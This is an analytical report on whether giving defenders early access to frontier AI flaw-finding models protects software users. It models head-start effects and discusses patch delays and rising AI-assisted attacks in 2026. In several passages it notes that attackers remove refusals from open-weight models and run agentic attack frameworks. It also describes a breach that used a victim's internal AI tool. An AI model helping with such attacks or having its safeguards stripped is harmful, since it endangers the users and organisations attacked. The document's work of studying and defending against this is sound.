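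As a safeguard, the policy commits Anthropic to trying to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain before it sends a project large numbers of findings. For Pixread that would mean about one finding a week. This commitment makes a 30-day limit workable for most flaws; the limit would otherwise be reckless for small projects. But the flaws Anthropic holds back stay unfixed, and the maintainers can't judge which to fix first.

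Some repairs take longer than 30 days plus the extension. The PHP patches, for example, took two months. Anthropic reserves the right to allow more time for exceptionally complex fixes. It also generally defers to maintainers on severity, so a project that honestly rates a flaw as medium gets 45 days.

### Waiting for users

Anthropic tracks flaws only until they are patched, and it warns that a patched flaw may still be open on users' machines. One of its best-known finds was in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and so pass off a copy of a bank's site as the real one. wolfSSL's developers have fixed it, so Anthropic counts it as patched. But wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so each manufacturer has to add the new version to its own software, and the products'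 owners then have to install the update.

HYVOR's four and a half hours for the PHP patches was exceptional. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, which ought to be patched fastest. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of them. Patching was slow for the first 30 days, and about 8% of the flaws were still open after a year. Verizon's 2025 edition found a median of 32 days for flaws in internet-facing devices, such as the gateways employees use to log in from home, but organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them. Both reports predate the surge of AI-found flaws. Patching may have sped up since then, or the larger number of patches may have slowed it.

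Anthropic's policy allows for some of this delay. The company will generally wait 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing the full technical details, down from about 45 under its earlier practice. If organisations still patch at the pace Verizon measured in 2024, more than half of the affected systems will be unpatched when the details appear. Attackers can find the flaw sooner by comparing the old and new code. Anthropic may extend the period when a patch is unusually hard to install or the software is unusually widespread, and wolfSSL would qualify on both grounds.

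## Whether a head start protects defenders

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally good model. The argument for such a head start has four premises:

1. Defenders get the capability before attackers do.
2. They use it on the software that attackers will target.
3. They find the flaws that attackers would have found.
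4. Users install the fixes before attackers catch up.

### What share of attackers' flaws a head start removes

Take all the flaws that attackers would find in their first year with an equal model. The share that a head start removes in time is

coverage × overlap × share fixed × share installed.

Coverage is the share of those flaws that are in software defenders have searched. Overlap is the share of the flaws in that software that defenders also find. The share fixed is the share of the flaws defenders find that maintainers patch before attackers catch up, and the share installed is the share of affected machines that have the patch by then. A longer lead gives defenders time to raise all four.

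Suppose that attackers would find 1,000 flaws. With coverage of 0.5, defenders search the software that contains 500 of them. With an overlap of 0.6, they find 300, and if maintainers fix 0.3 of those, 90 are patched. If half of the machines install the patches, attackers lose the equivalent of 45 flaws, or 4.5% of the total. The coverage figure is a guess. The patching and installation rates are roughly in line with the record, since open-source maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's reports by November and Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to install half of their most urgent patches.

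| Factor | Value | Result if it rises by 0.1 | Result if it rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | 5.4% | 9% |
| Overlap | 0.6 | 5.25% | 7.5% |
| Share fixed | 0.3 | 6% | 15% |
| Share installed | 0.5 | 5.4% | 9% |

A small increase raises the total most when it is made to the lowest factor, here the share of bugs fixed. A better model mainly raises overlap, and even perfect bug-finding would bring the total to only 7.5%. This is another reason to pay for maintainers' time, unless repairs turn out to be much harder to buy than searches.

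Individual products can differ widely from the average. A browser maker might search all its own code, fix nine-tenths of the bugs it finds and update nine-tenths of its users within weeks, which gives 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 49%. For a library used in household devices, with the same search and repair rates, fixes might reach only a tenth of the devices in that time, which gives about 5%.

Removing a share of the flaws does not prevent the same share of attacks, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If an attacker has three usable flaws in a target and defenders have a 4.5% chance of removing each one, the attacker loses all three about once in 11,000 cases. At 90%, that happens in 73% of cases. Early progress barely hinders an attacker who has several flaws to choose from, but it does more against attacks that need several flaws in sequence. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has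 cybersecurity experts rattled* relays Anthropic's claim that Mythos might chain five flaws into one attack. Removing 4.5% of flaws at random would break about a fifth of such chains, at least until the attacker replaced the missing flaw.

### Do attackers find the same flaws?

An overlap of 0.6 is far above the rates researchers measured when people searched for flaws. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often different parties reported the same flaw, looking mostly at flaws of high or critical severity.

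| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These are corrected figures. The rates the team published for Chrome and Firefox in July 2017 were higher, partly because Google's automatic testing system had generated many of Chrome's duplicates and some people had reported the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues also suggested in July that flaws the US government kept secret and others later rediscovered might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they dropped the calculation behind that claim in October.

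Even the corrected rates are probably too low. Few people report a flaw once a patch is out, so the count mostly leaves out later discoveries. It also leaves out anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet. OpenSSL's records don't list a duplicate even for Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, analyses records of more than 200 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90 days, 5.7% in a typical year and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

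RAND's measure is closer to the overlap in the formula, because it starts with flaws that exploit writers already hold and counts how many the public finds. If defenders found only 5.7% of attackers' flaws, the illustrative result would fall from 4.5% to 0.4%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and may not be typical. The dataset also comes from one group, so it cannot show how often two rival attackers hold the same flaw.

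#### Why models may overlap more than people

Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rate is low because private exploit writers look for different flaws from public researchers and use different methods. That explanation may not apply to models, because an attacker and a defender who run the same model, or two models with similar training, are likely to suspect the same lines of code. Thor Lancelot Simon made a weaker version of this argument in a 2004 mailing-list exchange with the security engineer Eric Rescorla. Simon argued that experts in a field tend to think alike and so find the same bugs, but Rescorla did not accept this.

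The overlap between the flaws defenders and attackers find also depends on how much flaws differ in difficulty. Suppose a program has 200 easy flaws, which any search finds 80% of the time, and 800 hard ones, which a search finds 5% of the time. Defenders find 160 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. Attackers find the same numbers, but defenders have already found 128 of the attackers' easy flaws and two of their hard ones. Defenders have therefore found 65% of the attackers' flaws, even though they have found only 20% of all the flaws in the program.

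The evidence from models so far is thin and varied:

- When OpenAI introduced Codex Security, its searches had led to 14 CVEs, and someone else had also reported two of those flaws. That is 14%, close to the human rate.
- OpenAI says Codex Security independently identified the faulty code behind four of six flaws that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a networking program, later fixed in one release.
- OpenAI found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5 during safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for new exploits. OpenAI says this prompted five of the six Firefox entries to withdraw.
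- More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger are duplicates of its own findings, so separate searches with its models do reach the same bugs.

The Firefox case is the most striking, because if all five entries relied on that flaw, one patch removed five working exploits. But it is one case, which OpenAI chose to publicise, and some entrants may have withdrawn for other reasons. The PHP flaws, which Calif and Wiz found separately, are another example of high overlap, but people noticed it because the flaws were important, and flaws that only one party finds do not attract the same attention.

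0.6 is plausible for easy flaws in popular software and probably too high for everything else. In a fairly simple controlled test, two teams could search the same recent code with different models and harnesses, then compare their confirmed findings.

### Does software run out of flaws?

Defenders could find nearly all the flaws in a program that had only 50, leaving attackers with little, but fixing 50 flaws out of 50,000 would hardly change an attacker's chances. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* made the number of flaws the central question in 2004. The paper assumed that people find flaws in no particular order, so the chance that somebody rediscovers a given flaw is at most the number of flaws ever found divided by the number that exist.

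A falling rate of discovery would suggest that a program is running out of undiscovered flaws. Rescorla found no clear fall in reports on single versions of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD or Red Hat Linux. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, the rate declined significantly for flaws from 1999 but showed no convincing trend for the other years tested. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate, and found no good evidence that finding and publishing flaws reduced the total cost of break-ins.

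Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* answered in 2006 with better data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers put security first. They used its code history to date the flaws reported over seven and a half years. Of 140 flaws, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they estimated with a statistical model that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found. The decline was slow, though, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws that eventually came to light. Ozment had given a more optimistic estimate in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but later added a note that depletion began later and went more slowly than he had predicted there.

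Nobody recorded how hard people were looking, so part of the fall could reflect waning interest. But a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, had a similar result. It followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and found that both became less vulnerable, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and OpenAI's models found one that was 23 years old. Both were already in the code when Ozment and Schechter's study ended. Even after years of improvement, Firefox needed 271 fixes in a single release. Flaws can therefore become scarce for one generation of searchers until a better method reveals more, and new code adds others.

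This makes depletion a more modest goal. Defenders need to remove most of the flaws that the next model available to attackers could find, rather than every flaw. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which suggests that this is possible for some projects. But few projects have been searched for flaws as often as curl had been, and its maintainers are unusually experienced.

Nobody knows whether later models will keep revealing new kinds of flaws. Alex Stamos described two possibilities to Platformer in April. If models are only one step beyond human ability, there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" to fix. In the pessimistic case, each new model will reveal classes of flaws that people had never imagined. A single head start could do lasting good if the pool is finite, but in the pessimistic case defenders would need a new one with every generation of models.

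### How long the lead lasts

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that rivals would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival probably ended before December 2026. Later in June 2026, OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders. It scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Mythos Preview had, though that benchmark does not test unaided attacks. By the autumn, OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical" for hacking ability.

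A rival's model does not end the defenders' lead if the rival restricts it too, because attackers need a model they can use without effective safeguards. The most likely source is an open-weight model, since attackers can remove its refusals. In April, Stamos estimated that defenders had "something like six months", until about October, before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. In the June dispute over Fable, he and other security leaders already considered Kimi 2.7 capable of the flaw-finding at issue, though Stamos did not think it could carry out fully autonomous attacks.

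Defenders' lead seems to have been longer in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap implies that typical leading models would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits around November 2026. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, so that lead would end in 2027. The lead in finding flaws may have lasted only a few months, since small open models could recognise some of the showcase flaws once someone pointed them to the right code. These dates are rough because a good harness can partly make up for a weaker model.

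Repairing software can take up most of a six-month head start. If a project needs 90 days to release a patch and its users need another 55 to update half of the copies in use, defenders with a 180-day lead must find the flaw in the first 35 days. A one-year lead would give them 220 days to search. Anthropic will soon ask projects to release patches for serious flaws within 30 days. If they do, a six-month lead leaves 95 days to search.

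Organisations that join late have less time. If Stamos's October estimate was right, the 150 Anthropic added in June had about four months. Their slow procedures may have used up much of that time before the first scan.

A lead can also become less useful as a skill approaches its ceiling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that leaders normally have better models than the people who copy them, which helps the leaders defend against misuse. Near a ceiling this advantage disappears, and safety depends on whether the skill favours attack or defence. Models are approaching the ceiling on tests like CyberGym, but they are still far from it at finding flaws in large, well-tested programs. Once attackers and defenders can find the same flaws, the defenders' remaining advantages are that they started earlier and can change the code.

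### When a patch helps attackers

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Users who install it promptly are safer, but those who don't may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. In 2004 Rescorla set out when publication is still worthwhile. Let *C*<sub>pub</sub> be the cost of attacks after the fix is public, *C*<sub>priv</sub> the cost of secret attacks before that, and *p* the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw. Finding and publishing reduces the expected damage only if

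*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

Suppose that attackers who read Pixread's patch would do $1 million of damage to websites that are slow to update, and that a secret campaign before the patch came out would do another $4 million. Publication then reduces expected damage if *p* is above 20%. Ozment and Schechter report that Rescorla's models gave flaws a half-life of between 10 months and 3.5 years. Those half-lives imply a 9% to 34% chance that somebody would find a given flaw within six months, so publication could raise or lower the expected damage in Pixread's case.

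Rescorla thought attacks using secret flaws were probably much less common than attacks using public ones, partly because some observers believed that a secret flaw leaked after about a month. RAND's estimate that these flaws last 6.9 years on average suggests that they stay secret far longer, which strengthens the case for publishing them. But AI has made publication riskier. RAND's exploit writers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and attackers with AI can now often do it from a patch in under an hour.

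A very successful search by defenders can make the problem worse. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws with a new model, and attackers with an older one would have found 100, including 60 of the same flaws. Overlap is a high 60%, but *p* is only 6%, because attackers would not have found the other 940. On average, publication then does more good than harm only if secret attacks do almost 16 times as much damage as the attacks that follow a patch.

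This overstates the harm, since *p* should cover the whole remaining life of the flaw. When attackers get the new model, they will find many of the 940 flaws. For those, publication brings the danger forward by some months but gives users a fix. A company that updates every week is better off as a result, while a neglected server is worse off because its owner will not install the patch either way.

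Defenders can avoid the problem by catching flaws before the software ships, because users then have no patch to install. Automatic updates come close to the same result. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and developers fixed three within days of introducing them. Early access therefore does more good when defenders use it to check new code as well as old code, although most of the present danger lies in old code.

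### What theories of attack and defence predict

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple models, including one of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, increased investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. This pattern would be good news for defenders if AI is now making it easy for both sides to search for flaws.

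A small calculation shows how this can happen and what it requires. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share *p* of them, and a share *q* of the defenders' finds gets fixed and installed in time. Attackers are left with

100 × *p* × (1 − *pq*)

usable flaws.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if every find is fixed and installed | Usable flaws if 15% are |
|---|---|---|
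| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 78 |
| 100% | 0 | 85 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers gain as both sides find more flaws, until each side finds half of them, and then lose ground. If defenders fix only 15% of what they find (the illustrative 0.3 × 0.5), attackers keep gaining throughout. The turning point is at *p* = 1/(2*q*), where *p* is the share of flaws each side finds and *q* is the share of defenders' finds that are fixed and installed in time. In this model, easier searching on both sides therefore eventually helps defenders only if *q* is above one half.

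In the same model, a head start helps defenders much less when few flaws are repaired. If defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 50%, attackers are left with five usable flaws instead of 25 when everything defenders find is repaired, but with 43 instead of 46 when only 15% is. Real searches are not independent, and more overlap between what the two sides find would help defenders somewhat, but it would not make up for uninstalled patches.

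The theory's optimistic half also assumes that defenders keep investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with organisations whose security lags behind their peers'. Many of them have not bought older security tools, let alone a frontier model. The balance could shift towards defence at Google and towards attack at a small hospital in the same year. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) likewise warned that AI might help attackers disproportionately, citing, among other concerns, the growing cost of running the best models. Credits offset that cost for defenders who receive them.

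People also mean different things by "the balance". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including how tempting it is to attack, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. A head start could make attacks harder without making the successful ones less damaging. The paper sensibly concludes that policy should try to move the balance towards defence, whichever side is ahead.

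#### Differential access

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a framework for "differential access", which means deliberately shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The framework has three levels. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities. They would manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and controls on what each user can do. They would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, except for a few trusted defenders.

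Developers following the framework choose defenders by how critical they are to others and how safely they can use the model. A large software supplier scores well on both. A small water utility is critical but poorly equipped, so a managed service would probably suit it better than direct access. Under one of the proposed schemes, a government or developer would keep a very strong model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences.

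The framework anticipated much of what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. In the formula, choosing the right defenders mostly raises coverage, and vetting them protects the lead. Neither gets a patch written or installed unless the developer also supplies help. IAPS recognised that many defenders lack the staff to use what they are given. Its later paper, *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argued that government is best placed to help with deployment. It added that developers choose participants without seeing the classified intelligence that shows what attackers are targeting.

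### When early access helps, does nothing or harms

Early access helps most when a defender owns the code, has engineers free to repair it and can update users automatically. Browser makers and cloud companies meet all three conditions. The gain is larger if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon, and it lasts longer if the next model does not reveal a new set. Other defenders can come close to these results with help. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that defenders gain a strong advantage from AI tools when they combine trusted access with quick prioritisation and effective repair, and that attackers will otherwise exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

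A head start does almost nothing when maintainers have too large a backlog to fix the findings before attackers catch up. It also does little for organisations that haven't patched known flaws. Ablon and Bogart point out that attackers use zero-days against targets that keep up with their patches, because known flaws are enough to break into the rest. A utility that is two years behind on updates would gain more from an engineer who installs them than from a model that finds new flaws.

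Early access is most likely to expose more people than it protects when defenders publish many flaws that attackers would not have found for years, in products whose owners rarely update them. The tools can also reach attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that software for detecting flaws may help attackers find and exploit them, and describes the net effect of defensive AI as an open question.

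Recording flaws before they are fixed creates a risk, because attackers could steal the records. When Glasswing began, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project, and Platformer added that thieves had more reason to steal Anthropic's models. Many of the roughly 28,000 candidates in Anthropic's backlog are probably false alarms or minor bugs, but an intruder who copied the list would get a head start on the maintainers, who have not yet heard about most of the flaws in it.

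## What attacks since April 2026 show

AI-assisted attacks have increased since the large support programmes began, but they mostly exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributes them to "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that let a model carry out an attack. Security testers designed these for work with the system owner's permission, but attackers now use them without it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names six of these frameworks, of which ARTEX is getting the most attention.

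The frameworks make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent can search everything a target has on the internet, learn from each failed attempt and run continuously. Attackers run the frameworks on cheap open models, or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. But the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks, and it thinks good security practice can prevent nearly all those it has seen.

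That judgement covers only attacks the NCSC can see. Today's agents make so many requests that defenders can easily notice them, whereas an intelligence service that quietly uses a flaw defenders don't know about may leave no evidence. The record probably understates such attacks.

Many attackers don't need a strong model. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, often running on older models with weak safeguards. One attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the model to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through an ordinary input such as a search box. Restricting Claude Mythos could not have prevented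 this attack, because the attacker already had a good enough model.

Even strong models tend to use easy methods of attack. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials (passwords and digital keys).

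### How large the rise is

Japan's privacy regulator has published some of the most detailed figures. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of unauthorised-access incidents that businesses reported, so readers can calculate daily averages.

| Period | Incidents reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
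| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate had nearly doubled by the summer, if the yearly figure covers the same businesses, and then rose fivefold between September and October. The 2026 figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true numbers are higher. But they count reports rather than attacks, and one break-in at a contractor may lead many of its clients to report. Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that break-ins through contractors have become more common. Publicity may also have prompted companies to check their systems. By 12 October Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

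AI's contribution to the increase is less certain. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's total includes every unauthorised access, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Security companies elsewhere were also busier in October. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, many of which put the increase between 30% and 100%. The Israeli company Sygnia saw attacks triple from a year earlier and had to turn victims away. Such firms profit from alarm, and victims turned away by one firm will call others, so counts of requests exaggerate the rise. Counts of completed cases avoid that problem, but they differ between firms. Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than in October 2025. Rapid7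 had 41% more, but its number of severe incidents stayed level.

On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure organisations around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the tools automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data. This is stronger evidence of AI's role than Japan's figures, but it gives little indication of scale. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI dated the campaigns to "at least October" and did not name victims or the groups responsible. Skinner adds that CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

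These accounts seem to conflict with what British officials saw earlier. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Delay may explain part of the difference, since victims can take weeks to notice and report a break-in. Attackers can also break into more organisations without using any of the newly found flaws, as the NCSC's later account describes.

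### How attackers got in

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October combined several ways in. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own report:

1. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
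2. In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job, with an offer from a company that did not exist. After several interviews they sent a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

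The only AI known to have been involved in the theft was the victim's own internal tool. The FBI attributes the attack to a North Korean group, which may use AI of its own, but North Korea denies involvement. None of the reported steps needed an undiscovered flaw in widely used software, so scanning open-source code would not have stopped them, but testing what an intruder could do with the internal AI tool might have.

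The attacks since April 2026 fit into six groups. Configuration mistakes get their own group because the FBI describes AI agents that chain several small ones together to take control of a system.

| Way in | Example | Could finding flaws have stopped it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw | The attempt on PHP four days before its patches | Yes, if users got the fix in time | Maintainers' time |
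| Known flaw, unpatched | Old weaknesses that the NCSC says victims should have patched | No | Staff to install patches |
| Wrong settings | The chained mistakes in the FBI's notice | Partly, if the search covers live systems | Staff to correct the settings |
| Stolen credentials | The last step at Binance | No | Short-lived keys and stronger sign-in |
| Deception of staff | Binance's fake job interview | No | Training, and separate computers for unfamiliar code |
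| Supplier | Breaches through contractors in Japan | Only if a flaw let the attacker into the supplier | Limits on what suppliers can reach |

The Argentine case is harder to classify because SQL injection is an old and well-understood type of flaw, but the owner may not have known that this website had one. A scan could have found it as easily as the attacker's agent did. But Anthropic and OpenAI's open-source searches look at shared code such as Pixread, and this flaw may well have been in code that only this organisation used. Credits would have helped only if someone at the organisation had time to run the scan and repair the site.

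Finding a flaw can also only change it from unknown to known but unpatched on every site that doesn't install the fix. Attackers with cheap agents are well equipped to find those sites.

Models can also help defend against the other ways attackers get in. Socket's system looks for tampered packages, and a model can check for suspicious logins. The FBI wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials, and have staff review the response afterwards. Even these simpler measures need somebody to set them up. David Chismon of the NCSC doubts that autonomous defence is mature enough to rely on yet, so he expects AI to favour attackers in the short term.

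If few attacks use unknown flaws, even a successful search for flaws will barely change the total number of attacks. Suppose a tenth of attacks use them and a head start removes 4.5% of those flaws, as in the earlier illustration. If attacks fall in proportion, the head start prevents 0.45% of all attacks, which is too few to detect in yearly totals that move by tens of percent. But a single flaw that exposes much of the web, as in the PHP case, could matter far more than its share of attacks suggests.

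### Two exploited flaws out of 442

VulnCheck compared the 442 CVEs it had traced to Anthropic with its own list of flaws that attackers have used. By 9 November it had found two matches (0.45%). VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger from such flaws has been exaggerated, but the figure could have several explanations.

A low exploitation rate could mean that the programme succeeded. If Anthropic reported a flaw, the maintainers fixed it and users installed the fix promptly, attackers would have found little left to exploit.

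It could also mean that the flaws were irrelevant to attackers. Attackers who can get in with a reused password have no reason to build an exploit for a flaw in an image library. Some of the 442 flaws may also be too minor or too hard to reach to be worth exploiting.

Or attackers may have had too little time. VulnCheck's 442 CVEs accumulated at an average of 63 a month, so many were only weeks old in November. This explanation is weaker for flaws that attackers can exploit soon after a patch comes out than for flaws in device software, which owners update so slowly that an attack in 2028 could still work.

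The number is also too small to support much of a conclusion. If attackers normally target 1% of comparable flaws, they would target about four of 442 on average, but two or fewer nearly one time in five by chance. VulnCheck's list includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so the true number may be higher.

Irrelevance seems the most likely main reason for now, because the NCSC's account suggests that attackers had plenty of older weaknesses to use. Success would be more plausible if installation records showed that nearly all users of the affected software had updated within days. If most users had not updated that quickly, their safety would be due more to attackers' lack of interest.

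The timing of the two attacks also matters. If attackers used a flaw before its patch came out, Anthropic was right to look for it, but the fix came too late. If they started afterwards, they may have found the flaw by studying the patch.

### Why a rise in attacks does not show that early access failed

Attack counts alone can't show whether early access helped, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without it. Suppose that severe break-ins rose from 1,000 a year to 1,500 after the programmes began. Early access prevented 200 a year if there would otherwise have been 1,700, but added 100 if there would otherwise have been 1,400.

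Too much else changed in 2026 to estimate the missing number from the trend. Attack frameworks spread, and capable open models became cheap. AI misuse was also well under way before Glasswing. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It concluded that skill at directing the model through an operation was now a better sign of a dangerous user than technical knowledge. An attacker with that skill can do a lot with an old model and a good harness.

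Good news is also hard to attribute to the programmes. The months before September might have been just as quiet, and Rapid7's count of severe incidents just as steady, without any early access.

The rise is evidence against the more ambitious hope that giving a few hundred organisations strong models first would be enough to hold off a wave of AI-assisted attacks. It is also a reason to think that attackers depend less than previously estimated on the flaws defenders have been searching for.

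Early access is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, but the NCSC's evidence indicates that these attackers used old weaknesses. There is more reason to worry about outages. CyberScoop reports that widespread patching of flaws found with AI appears to have partly caused recent ones in the United States. A fair assessment of the programmes would subtract that damage from whatever harm they prevented.

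### Comparisons that would help

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares attacks on organisations or projects with and without this support. The obvious one would compare Glasswing's partners with similar organisations outside it, before and after they got the model. If severe break-ins rose from 5 to 6 per 100 partners and from 5 to 9 per 100 non-partners, the estimated effect would be

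(6 − 5) − (9 − 5) = −3 per 100.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Anthropic chose partners for their importance, and important organisations attract better attackers and employ better defenders. Comparing the partners who joined in April with those who joined in June would reduce this problem, since Anthropic selected both groups. Researchers could also compare euro-area banks, which still lacked Mythos in July, with American banks that had it, though few banks are known to have been partners.

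Partners and non-partners also affect each other. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, non-partners that use Windows benefit too, so comparing the two groups understates the programme's benefit. The comparison overstates it if attackers give up on well-defended partners and turn to easier targets.

Sample size is another difficulty. If 5% of organisations suffer a severe break-in each year and early access halves that rate, a study needs about 900 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Glasswing has roughly 200 members, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as how many weaknesses an outside tester finds in a week.

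OpenAI's $1 billion in credits would allow a better study. OpenAI does not promise credits to every applicant, so if demand exceeds supply, it could choose among equally deserving small utilities by lottery and admit the rest six months later. The two groups would then differ systematically only in when they got credits. By September, Daybreak had about as many approved organisations and workspaces as such a study would need. Half the utilities could get credits alone and half could get credits and an engineer's help, which would also test whether labour is the real shortage.

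Open-source projects would be easier to study than organisations. Patch the Planet cannot reach every project at once, so its organisers could list willing projects and scan them in random order. After six months, a newer model could search both the scanned projects and those still waiting. If it found an average of seven serious flaws in each scanned project and twelve in each of the others, the earlier work would have removed about five flaws per project that attackers with the newer model could have found. This would give an answer long before there were enough real attacks to compare. Comparing projects that signed up for OSS Scanner with those that did not could mislead, because projects that sign up probably already have more time for repairs.

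An analyst could also turn VulnCheck's count into a proper comparison. They would match each Anthropic CVE with others of similar severity in similar software from the same month, then record how many in each group attackers exploited within 90 days, before and after the patch.

The most direct check would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to search their own records whenever investigators discover that attackers have used an unknown flaw. If neither had found the flaw, their searches need to improve. If one of them had found it months earlier and it was still waiting for review or repair, more money for people to do that work might have prevented the attack. Anthropic's published hashes would help outsiders check its answer. The developers could run this check now, without a control group.
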